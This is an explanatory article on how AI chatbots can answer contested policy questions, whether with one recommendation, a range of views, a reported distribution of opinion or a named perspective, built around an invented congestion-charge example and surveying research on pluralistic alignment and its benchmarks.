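# One Recommendation, a Range of Views or a Chosen Perspective in Policy Advice from AI Systems

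## Four ways to answer a contested policy question

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about public policy. Some of their questions have answers that anyone can look up, such as the current rate of a tax. Others are contested policy questions, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. On a contested policy question, informed people disagree about what a public body should do, and no available test settles the disagreement.

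A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can answer a contested policy question in four ways. It can recommend one course of action, set out the range of reasonable views, set out that range and report how many people hold each view, or argue from a perspective the user has named. The form of the answer matters because the user usually can't check the advice afterwards.

### Why policy advice has no answer key

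In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that policies aimed at social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", and that a pluralistic society has no objective definition of equity. That overstates the case a little, since much of the disagreement about a policy is over facts. But even the facts can be hard to establish, as with a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a crowded district.

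To work out who gains, Resources' *We Need to Know More about Who Benefits from Policies* sorts drivers into two groups, leaving aside improvements to public transport. People who give up a car trip because of the fee are worse off, since they would have preferred to drive. People who keep driving pay the fee but lose less time in traffic, so whether they come out ahead depends on how many minutes they save and how much they value that time. A city has to estimate all of this before it starts charging the fee.

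Experts make different estimates of a policy's effects. Before New York began charging drivers in Manhattan, the region's transit authority forecast that traffic there would fall only because through trips would go around the island, which might move congestion and air pollution to the Bronx and other outlying areas. In Columbia Business School's *There's Only One Way to Fix New York's Traffic Gridlock*, researchers who had studied Manhattan traffic for decades replied that the authority had underestimated how readily drivers switch to other ways of travelling.

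Some limited evidence on that dispute has since arrived. In August 2026, more than a year and a half after tolling began, the New York City Health Department published its first comprehensive evaluation of the charge's effect on air quality, which The Jewish Press reported in *Study Finds Air Quality Improvement After a Year of Congestion Pricing* (2026). The department found no extra pollution attributable to the charge in the neighbourhoods along the main highways, which counts against the worst fears about diverted traffic. It also found little benefit, and the health commissioner said that the charge had made no difference to the city's air. The researchers needed a year of measurements on either side of the start date, a control site that the charge did not affect, and a statistical model to separate out weather and wildfire smoke. Slower effects, such as changes in where people choose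 to live, will take much longer to show, and only if the charge survives. Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's attempt to end it in November 2026.

Even with perfect forecasts, a city would have to decide whether a congestion charge is fair. *Can Targeted Transfer Payments Foster Equity in Congestion Pricing Programs?* (Sallee and Tarduno, 2022) reports that these charges tend to be regressive, weighing more heavily on people with low incomes, and that rebates can soften this without making the charge less efficient, though some people may still end up worse off. A traffic model can't determine how much those losses should count. Polls of economists can also leave that question out. The Economic Society of Australia's *Congestion pricing* (2018) includes a proposition that was also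 put to panels in the United States and Europe. It states that more congestion charges, with the proceeds used to lower other taxes, would make citizens "on average better off". An economist can agree with that and still oppose a charge whose costs fall mainly on cleaners and night-shift nurses.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, numbers included. A city official asks a chatbot whether the city should introduce a congestion charge. There are three options: no charge, a charge with rebates for low-income drivers, and a full charge that everyone pays at the same rate. Someone has already put the question to 100 experts, of whom 20 favour no charge, 50 favour the charge with rebates and 30 favour the full charge. A model could answer the official in any of these ways:

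| Form of answer | What the official reads |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Introduce the charge, with rebates for low-income drivers. It will cut traffic, and the rebates protect the people least able to pay. |
| Range of reasonable views | Some people oppose any charge, because drivers without a usable bus or train would pay for trips they cannot avoid. Others want a charge with rebates, to cut traffic without hitting the poorest. Others want a full charge, because it is simple to run and leaves more money for public transport. |
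| Reported distribution | Of 100 experts, 20 favour no charge, 50 a charge with rebates and 30 a full charge. (Their reasons follow.) |
| Answer from a named perspective | You asked how night-shift workers would see this. They travel when few buses run, so they would prefer no charge, and would accept one with rebates if the night hours were free. |

The recommendation in the table matches the most common expert view, but a single recommendation won't always do so. A model could recommend the full charge just as fluently. The range of views reads as if the three camps were the same size, which can create false balance, where views are presented as equally supported when they are not. Shares correct that impression, but only for a particular reference group, the people whose views the answer describes. Residents or delivery drivers might split quite differently from the experts. The night-shift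 answer is not a claim about what is best for the city as a whole.

### Three definitions of pluralism

Most of the vocabulary for these forms comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values and perspectives.

The four ways build on a distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if it can be verified conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A popular view can therefore count as reasonable even if the evidence for it is weak, as can a view with suggestive evidence but few supporters. Developers may also exclude some answers from the top down, for instance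 on safety grounds.

For a question *x*, the set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, a term that political scientists use for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time:

*W*(*x*) = { *y* : *y* is a reasonable answer to *x* }

A model *M* has Overton pluralism if it returns the whole window, so that *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). It can do this in one response if that response includes all the reasonable answers. In the congestion case the window contains three answers, so a model that recommends only one doesn't meet the definition, even though that answer is reasonable. The definition doesn't set a threshold for "significant", and reasonable views are hard to identify in practice.

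Steerable pluralism needs a second input, an attribute *a* from a set *A* of attributes such as cultures, schools of thought or values. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if its response *M*(*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects *a*, meaning it is consistent with *a* or follows from it. Some attributes narrow the answer more than others. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a strict ethical framework may leave only one option, whereas the members of a population may still disagree. Experts on the charge, for example, are split three ways, so an official who asks for "the experts' view" could be asking for any of three positions.

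Researchers disagree on whether personalisation belongs under this heading. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places it there because developers are steering the model towards a particular user's values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a related but separate problem, since predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement among many people. Keeping personalisation separate seems sensible for policy advice. An official who requests the night-shift workers' view knows whose perspective she is reading, but she would not know if a chatbot had guessed her politics and tailored its answer without telling her.

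Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. A model has it, with respect to a population, if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

*P*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*ₕ(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where *m* stands for the model, *h* for humans and *g* for the reference group. With the 100 experts as the group, the target is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

The group has to be explicit because a model can match a whole population well but match its parts badly. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these two probabilities still correctly predicts 0.5 overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

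### Sampled views and reported distributions

A model can meet the definition of distributional pluralism without telling anyone what share of experts holds each view. If 1,000 officials ask about the congestion charge, the model could give each of them a single view, drawn at random in proportion to its support among the experts. It would advise about 500 officials to introduce the charge with rebates, about 300 to make everyone pay in full, and about 200 to have no charge. Its answers would match the spread of expert views overall, but each official would see what looks like an ordinary single recommendation. If two officials compared their advice, there would be a 62% chance that it conflicted (1 − 0.2² − 0.5² − 0.3²). An official who asked three separate times would have only an 18% chance of seeing all three views (6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3).

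An answer that reports the distribution of views shows every reader how opinion is split. This is not distributional pluralism, since everyone gets the same answer. In their discussion of Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that stating the support for each view may remedy false balance. The uses they give for distributional pluralism are mostly simulations, such as trying out a survey on a model before sending it to people. Random variation in the answers is the purpose of such simulations, but in advice to one person it would leave the view they receive to chance.

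Experiments show that a model can be good at reporting a distribution but bad at sampling from it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word were far from the stated bias. The results were much closer when the researchers asked for the distribution in words or for a string of 30 flips.

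They found a similar gap on questions about political opinions, cultural values and taste in books. They measured it by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the group's shares for each answer, so 0 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated a group's answers as percentages and 0.550 on its next-word probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. Temperature scaling, a statistical correction of the probabilities, reduced the 0.550 to 0.273.

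Those models are old, but newer ones show the same gap. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three open-weight models to predict the opinions of particular groups on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer the model gave the largest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. The models' next-word probabilities were concentrated on one or two options, while their stated percentages were spread slightly more evenly than the real ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports similar results for most general-purpose models, although models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. None of this work tests congestion charges or the strongest current chatbots, but it suggests that a model could correctly state that half of the experts want rebates and then recommend the full charge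 nearly every time it is told to answer as one of them.

### Disaggregated labels

The views a model can report or sample depend on which views its training data preserve. In machine learning, a label is a judgement that a person, called an annotator, attaches to an example. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) distinguishes aggregated labels, which merge the annotators' votes into one answer, often by majority, from disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's judgement. Soft labels record the proportion of votes for each answer instead of a single choice.

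Aggregating the 100 expert votes into one label gives "charge with rebates", which won a plurality with exactly half the votes, and discards the other 50. Training a model on this label treats the question as having one right answer. The soft label keeps the proportions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 but not who voted for what, so an official can't use it to find out what the transport economists among the experts think. That requires the individual labels and some information about each expert. The experts' written reasons would also help.

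The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists on policy, publishes individual votes, confidence scores and comments next to the panel's median. It once asked whether making the 2017 US tax cuts permanent would measurably increase economic growth. The median vote was "disagree", but Chad Syverson voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 4 and commented that it was a tough one.

Developers can train on such records using the majority label, the distribution of labels, or the labels of individual annotators (*What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026). *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a gradual move towards the last two. An influential method from 1979 assumed that each item had one hidden true label and explained dissent by the annotators' error rates. On that assumption, the 30 experts who want a full charge are less reliable than their colleagues, which is an odd conclusion when the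 dispute is about fairness. Newer methods predict each annotator's judgement separately. Jury learning, for example, lets its user choose the make-up of a panel and see how that panel would vote. Another method, in *Labels have Human Values* (2026), groups labels by the values behind them, so that a model can answer from one set of values or from each of the common sets in turn to produce a range.

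Much of this research deals with judgements such as whether a post is offensive, and it is uncertain how well it carries over to expert policy advice. Some disagreements also don't reflect considered views. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time, so some of the experts might well vote differently next month. The labels also record support only for the options offered. If nobody offered the 100 experts a higher parking tax, their labels won't show any support for it, however carefully the developer keeps them separate.

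Three tests apply to any answer the official receives. Decision usefulness is whether the answer helps her reach a decision that fits the facts and her own priorities. Neutrality is whether it avoids favouring a political side. One measure of neutrality is slant, the degree to which readers judge that the answer favours a side. Resistance to manipulation is how well the form of answer protects her from influence that bypasses her own weighing of reasons.

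## Giving one recommendation

When a chatbot tells the official to introduce the charge with rebates, it condenses many people's views into one instruction. Much of this happens in training, long before she asks her question. Developers can combine people's judgements in several ways, and the choice of method can change which option the model recommends, even if the judgements stay the same.

### Majority labels

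The simplest way is to train on the majority label, which reduces the 100 experts' judgements to "charge with rebates". Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded answer. With the majority label the loss is

−log *p*(rebates)

which is smallest when the model gives rebates a probability of 1. If the developer had kept all 100 labels, the average loss would be

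−0.2 log *p*(no charge) − 0.5 log *p*(rebates) − 0.3 log *p*(full charge)

which is smallest at probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Keeping the labels doesn't guarantee different advice, since a chatbot that always picks its most probable answer would still recommend rebates every time. But a model trained on the majority label has no way to tell this question from one on which 98 of the experts agreed.

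The majority label also depends on how the survey's designers divided the options. Suppose they had offered two rebate schemes, one based on income and one on neighbourhood, and the 50 experts had split 25 to 25 between them. The full charge, with 30 votes, would have become the label even though no expert had changed their mind.

### Pooled preference training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from people's preferences, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The standard formula for fitting the scores is

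*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp *u*(*a*) / (exp *u*(*a*) + exp *u*(*b*))

where *u*(*a*) is the score of answer *a*. Equal scores predict an even split among the raters, and a wider gap predicts a more lopsided one. Each answer has only one score, so the formula can't express that transport economists prefer *a* while taxi drivers prefer *b*.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed the effect of such differences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the other options.

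The Borda count uses complete rankings, so the invented example needs second and third choices. Suppose the 50 experts who favour rebates prefer a full charge to no charge. The 30 who favour a full charge prefer no charge to rebates, because they think a rebate scheme would cost too much to run. The 20 who oppose any charge prefer a full charge to rebates, because it is simpler. The table gives the percentage of experts who prefer the row's option to the column's.

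| | No charge | Charge with rebates | Full charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | – | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Charge with rebates | 50 | – | 50 | 50 |
| Full charge | 80 | 50 | – | 65 |

The full charge has the highest average, so the reward model would score it highest and the chatbot would learn to recommend it. But only 30 of the 100 experts put it first, and their majority label is still the charge with rebates. The full charge comes out ahead because of the experts' second choices. If both of the smaller camps had ranked rebates second, rebates would have won by 75 to 55.

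Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also lets raters gain by lying. Suppose the 30 experts who want a full charge secretly prefer rebates to no charge. If they said so, the average for rebates would rise to 65 and tie with the full charge. They can make the full charge win outright by ranking rebates last.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. Most would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone,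 however many there are. In the congestion case, a nurse who would lose a large part of her wages to a full charge counts as much as a driver who would hardly notice it.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers that the developer picks uniformly at random, and real training has neither. Raters also compare whole answers, so they may reward clear writing or a pleasant tone. An answer that sets out all three options could get the top score if enough raters like it. The theorem therefore describes how training combines raters' conflicting preferences, but it doesn't imply that a chatbot will take a side.

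Some evidence suggests that chatbots settle on one reading of a situation even when the facts don't support it. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 24 descriptions of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. Only 9 of the 72 answers kept the uncertainty open. The other 63 used hedging words such as "maybe" but still steered the reader towards a single interpretation. This was a small study of personal situations, with models from March 2025 and one person coding the answers, so it is weak evidence about policy advice.

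Developers can at least measure how much disagreement among raters a reward model hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a version that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when they used only the helpfulness ratings, and 77% when they used only the harmlessness ratings. The figure fell to 53% when they combined the two sets, a sign that the ratings depended on something missing from the model's input. The method can detect disagreement, but it doesn't identify who disagrees or why.

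### The discursive dilemma

A recommendation often rests on several judgements. Suppose three experts agree that the city should introduce the charge only if it cuts congestion and the revenue will be rebated. They disagree on whether those two conditions hold:

| | It cuts congestion | Revenue will be rebated | Introduce the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
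| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A panel of 300 experts with the same split would give the same result.

The recommendation then depends on which labels the developer pooled. A model trained on the majority's view of the premises, and told to apply the experts' rule, would recommend the charge, while one trained on the majority's final recommendation would recommend against it. If the developer pooled all three columns separately, the official could receive advice that the charge cuts congestion, that the revenue will be rebated, and that she should reject the charge.

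Pooling the premises gives the official a chain of reasoning she can check, but two of the three experts would reject its conclusion. Pooling the conclusions gives advice that most of them would endorse, but "Reject the charge" leaves out their reasons, which differ. B doubts the rebates and C doubts the effect on traffic. If the official knew that, she could write the rebates into the city's rules, which would meet B's objection and create a majority for the charge.

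### Whose view the recommendation carries

In these examples the reference group is known. But commercial chatbots learn from large amounts of text and from raters whose names aren't published, so researchers have to infer whose views the chatbots express by comparing their answers with what identifiable groups have said.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) does this with a US procedure called notice and comment. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone can comment on it, and the agency has to answer the significant comments before it finalises the rule. The dataset contains 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. The evidence is smaller than the total number of comments suggests, because the Federal Communications Commission alone received 30.6 million of them, many from organised campaigns, and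 the test of language models uses only 558 rulemakings with 13,824 comments.

To match comments to rules, the researchers used language models to split each rule into provisions, such as a single obligation or prohibition, and each comment into claims. Software merged near-identical comments so that a letter-writing campaign counted once. A search then found candidate pairs of claims and provisions with similar meanings, a smaller trained model scored the pairs, and GPT-5-mini evaluated those above a cut-off.

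The researchers could check part of this because the Federal Communications Commission, unusually, cited individual comments in its replies in a 2017 proceeding. The pipeline found 88% of the matches that an earlier study had recovered from those citations. It looks less reliable at other agencies. At six of them, including the Food and Drug Administration, the trained model scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although each had at most 25 true matches to test it on.

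In the test, five models read proposed rules and wrote the claims they expected commenters to make. GPT-4o-mini compared each claim with the most similar real ones and labelled each pair as the same, related, opposing or different. Without personas, only 18–30% of the models' claims were the same as a real one, though their framing and style matched much more often, at 65–82%. More than half of the models' claims were on a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that none of them had. An unmatched claim may still be a good one that commenters missed.

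To see whose side the models took, Spangher and colleagues looked only at pairs in which the two claims addressed the same point, and calculated the percentage that agreed:

| Model | Government | Industry | Labour unions | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 59 | 38 | 57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65 | 60 | 48 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 68 | 61 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 44 | 26 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 55 | 46 | 53 |

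The models agreed with as many as 68% of government commenters' claims and as few as 26% of labour unions', but these two figures come from different models. For GPT-5, the gap between the two groups is five points, well within the margin of error. The percentages cover only the 21–33% of model claims that were paired with a real commenter's claim, and they depend on the "opposing" label, the least reliable one assigned by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. When four other models rechecked the pairs with that label, they confirmed only 18–33% of them, although two of the four also found low agreement with unions when they judged the full set.

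It is unclear whether the models agree with unions less than people do. The paper's main text says that they do, since other commenters also agree with unions less than with any other group, but the models agree with them even less. An appendix reaches the opposite conclusion, that the models take the median commenter's side. The comparison within the same rulemakings has only six pairs involving unions, far too few to decide the matter. Part of the gap comes from subject matter, since about three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims, and the models tended to side against safety arguments whoever made them.

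The models also recommended amending a rule more often than rejecting it. GPT-5-mini recommended changes in 86% of its claims and opposed the proposal in 5%, compared with 44% and 30% for human commenters. Its arguments were mostly about procedure and seldom appealed to values or personal experience. If the tendency to recommend amendments carries over to city policy, a chatbot would lean towards "yes, with rebates" and away from "no charge" whatever the experts thought. That is only a guess, because the models in this test wrote dozens of claims about each rule and never had to give a final verdict. They also argued both sides of 18% of the real claims they addressed.

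Spangher and colleagues then asked the models to write as seven kinds of commenter, including a union, a company and a law firm. These personas changed the side a model took. GPT-5 agreed with 76% of the unions' claims when it wrote as a government body and with 51% when it wrote as an individual. But the personas hardly changed which arguments the models covered, and the share of model claims that matched a real one moved by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models reproduced more of the real claims, mainly because most models wrote several times as many claims. Claims that a model wrote as a union were barely more likely to match the unions' real claims than to match those of any other group.

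Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules raised its match rate from 18% to 25%, more than any persona did. The models seem able to take a group's side but not to predict what the group would bring up. However, each persona had only one short prompt, and none of the models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so better prompts or newer models may do better.

A measure of good advice can easily become a measure of agreement with the people proposing a law. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification for each. Another language model scored how close each answer came to the real justification. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged above 4.6 out of 5, and three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4. A model can score high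 by reproducing the case for a law, even if the law is a bad idea.

Someone seeking advice can learn more from the mistakes in that test. The models did well on routine legislation, such as laws that put EU directives into effect, but made up plausible reasons for politically unusual proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. Someone who asked the chatbot because she didn't know the file would probably miss these errors, though a legislator who knew it would catch some of them.

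### Recommendations drawn from reports

Single recommendations have been more successful when the model is given the evidence and the question is narrow. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) introduces PubRec-Bench, a dataset built from 110 British and American reports on social care, such as reviews of serious incidents involving children. Two people read each report and paired the evidence with the recommendations that clearly followed from it, which left 493 recommendations. Three models then received the evidence and wrote their own recommendations.

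Experts with experience of government policymaking rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations. They judged about 60% of them actionable, meaning that an agency could carry them out. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave the recommendations about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and about 2.5 for agreement with the report's own recommendations. A recommendation could therefore follow from the evidence and still differ from the one in the report, which makes the human-written version a poor standard for judging the model's answers, even on questions much less political than a congestion charge.

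It also makes quality hard to measure automatically. Edwards and colleagues tried several automatic scores, including word overlap with the human version and ratings by other language models, but none closely matched the experts' judgments. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ rated their own recommendations higher. The experts didn't agree closely with one another either. A newer model than GPT-4o might well produce more usable recommendations, but a developer would still need experts to find out.

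### The case for committing

Even so, a chatbot may sometimes be right to give a verdict. The official eventually has to put one proposal to the city council, and doing nothing is also a decision. If she asks which option looks best and gets only a list of opinions, she still has to do the work she wanted help with. A verdict can serve users badly if their values differ from the majority's, and it may persuade them too much. But human advisers also give verdicts, and officials would find their advice less useful if they didn't.

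A clear claim is also easier to check than a vague one such as "some people worry about diverted traffic." New York's transit authority forecast where traffic would go, so researchers could dispute its assumptions before the charge began and the city could measure air quality afterwards.

In many cases in Spangher and colleagues' data, a specific claim seems to have influenced the final rule. One commenter on a proposed airspace restriction pointed out that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule added a 36-day cap on its use. In a sample of 1,000 comments matched to provisions that agencies had changed or added, the final text used a comment's wording in about 11% of the changed provisions and 26% of the added ones. Shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, but an agency can adopt or reject a suggestion only if it is specific enough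 to act on.

People can criticize a claim in this way only if its reasons come with it. For PubRec-Bench, policy experts wrote a prompt that told the models to leave out the context and rationale. That may suit someone drafting from a report she has already read. But if the chatbot left them out when answering the official's question, the official would not be able to tell whether it was relying on a traffic forecast, a view about fairness or a rebate scheme that the city has no power to run.

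Some policy questions, or parts of them, have a best-supported answer. If two rebate schemes protect the same drivers equally well and one costs half as much to run, a chatbot should say which is cheaper and recommend it. Listing a case for each would create a false balance. A single recommendation can also be reasonable when people disagree about values, if most of them find the option acceptable. If both of the smaller camps rank rebates second, recommending rebates gives nobody their last choice. If both rank rebates last, it gives half of the experts the outcome they like least. The majority label is the same in both cases, but a developer who kept the full rankings could tell them apart.

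## Presenting the range of reasonable views

A chatbot that sets out the range of views has to identify the three camps, though it doesn't have to pick one. In the invented case, someone had already sorted the experts by the option they favoured, but nobody has done this for most real questions. For those, a developer has to collect opinions, group them into distinct views, exclude the unreasonable ones, write an answer that includes the rest, and check that the people who hold each view recognise it in the answer.

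### From opinions to views

Developers can ask people for their opinions or gather what people have already written. Online discussions are a plentiful but messy source. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can count and match opinions, draws on Reddit comments and warns that loosely related material can get into the data. In a debate about a congestion charge, for example, a complaint about parking fines could be recorded as a view on the charge.

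Grouping opinions by their wording can put different camps together. "The charge is fair only with rebates" and "The charge is unfair even with rebates" share most of their words but express different views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups participants who voted alike on one another's statements, using a method from Polis, a system for large online consultations. The method treats each person's votes as coordinates (1 for agree, −1 for disagree, 0 for neutral) and measures the distance between two people using only the statements both voted on. Someone too far from every existing group starts a new one, and groups that are too similar merge. The researchers tried many settings for each question and kept the result with the most clearly separated groups.

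The groups seem to reflect real differences. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. They approved of 49% of the statements from outside it and disapproved of 38%. The 49% approval also suggests that the views overlap a good deal. For example, someone who wants rebates and someone who wants a full charge would probably agree that the city has too much traffic.

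The developer then decides which groups to leave out. Since Sorensen and colleagues' definition sets no cut-off, this is a matter of judgement.

The answer also has to state each view in terms its holders would accept. "Some people oppose the charge because they like driving" mentions opponents of the charge, but a night-shift worker with no bus home wouldn't recognise her own view in it. A program that only checks whether an answer mentions opposition would miss this problem, so the last step is to ask the people who hold the view whether they accept how it is stated.

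### Coverage and validity

Coverage is the fraction of reasonable views that an answer represents. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the fraction of the presented views that people actually hold:

coverage = |*O*ₘ ∩ *O*ₕ| / |*O*ₕ|

validity = |*O*ₘ ∩ *O*ₕ| / |*O*ₘ|

Here *O*ₕ is the set of views that people hold or regard as defensible, *O*ₘ is the set the model presents, and *O*ₘ ∩ *O*ₕ is the set of views in both.

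Suppose the official gets an answer that describes "no charge" and "charge with rebates" but omits the full charge. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1. A second answer describes all three camps and adds five positions that the model made up, so its coverage is 1 and its validity is 3/8. The second answer scores higher on coverage, but the official has to work out which of its eight positions anyone would defend at a council meeting. Training a model only to raise coverage would reward it for making the list longer.

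Validity doesn't catch every kind of padding. An answer could present the rebate scheme three times in different words, and each version would match a view that people hold. So Wu and Bodhwani also recommend removing duplicates before counting.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured both quantities on creative tasks, one of which asked for alternative uses of common objects. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0.3 to 1.0. On average, the share of human ideas that the five models reached rose from 21% to 50%, while the share of model ideas that fell within the human range dropped from 97% to 92%. That looks like a good tradeoff for listing uses of an object, but an invented policy position could do more harm.

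They also measured how much of the human range a second group of people covered. With a sample the same size as the model's, this group covered 89%, so even people fall short of full coverage.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark called OvertonBench to measure coverage. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the 60 questions covered political subjects such as tariffs, health care and gun control. The other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

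Each participant answered three questions, which gives about 60 people per question. They wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight models from around early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They rated how well each answer represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and voted on at least ten statements by other people.

An answer covers a view if the people who hold that view give the answer an average rating of at least 4. This is stricter than the paper's formal definition, which requires only that a majority of the group feel represented. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 2, most of the group feels represented, but the average is 3.8, so the view doesn't count as covered.

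One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes produced six views, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, that the law should be stricter, and about 5% held the second, a mixed position that accepted some regulation while affirming gun rights. Its coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, which rises to about 0.66 when each view is weighted by its share of participants. The other seven models covered none of the six views.

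The next table gives the results for all 60 questions. The researchers adjusted the models' scores for differences in difficulty between questions.

| | Each view counts equally | Views weighted by support |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest-scoring model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Best answers of all eight pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Hypothetical answer covering one view | 0.169 | – |
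| Hypothetical answer covering only the largest view | – | 0.524 |

A typical answer covered about two views in five, and the answers from all the models together covered about seven in ten. When views were weighted by support, only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical answer that satisfied the largest group and ignored everyone else. This comparison is a little unfair to the models because it assumes that the one-sided answer would satisfy everyone in the largest group, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

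The models did worse on political questions, averaging about 0.28, compared with 0.43 on the others. DeepSeek V3 ranked last on the political questions but first on the rest, while o4-mini ranked first on the political questions and seventh on the rest. A city choosing a chatbot for policy advice should therefore give more weight to the political scores than to the overall ones.

The scores also depend on what counts as a view. The political questions produced between 3 and 19 views each, and the published shares imply that some views had only one holder. On gay conversion therapy, for example, two of the 13 views accounted for 82% of participants, which leaves about one person for each of the other 11. Not all of these views belong in the window, either under the definition's standard of a "significant part of the population" or by common sense. OvertonBench in effect skips the exclusion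 step, so models lose points for missing views that a stricter benchmark would have dropped, and can gain points for covering them. On whether Russia is an ally, three models covered half of the eight views, but only about four people held those views.

The cut-off of 4 matters less for comparing models. The researchers tried cut-offs down to 3.6 and found the same three models at the top, although lowering the cut-off can raise scores but not reduce them. They didn't test answers written by people, so it is unclear how close to 1 a good human adviser would score.

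### Scores for newer models

Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They gave it a participant's written view and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 they got by averaging the person's other ratings. The predictions were more useful for ranking models, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first of the eight models on the political questions, where participants had ranked it seventh.

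Using this judge, the researchers scored three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. The older o4-mini, which also ranks among the more politically slanted models in a separate study, got 0.362. Newer models therefore don't seem to cover more views automatically. An error as large as the one for Claude, about 0.10, could reorder the top of this list. All three newer models have since had successors.

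### Training a model to cover more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present a range of views without being asked for one. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 perspectives on about 31,000 everyday situations, written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed near-duplicates and had another model write more perspectives for any situation with fewer than five left. The resulting dataset covered about 30,800 situations. The "human" views in this method are therefore mostly written by a model and approved by people, whereas the participants in OvertonBench wrote their own.

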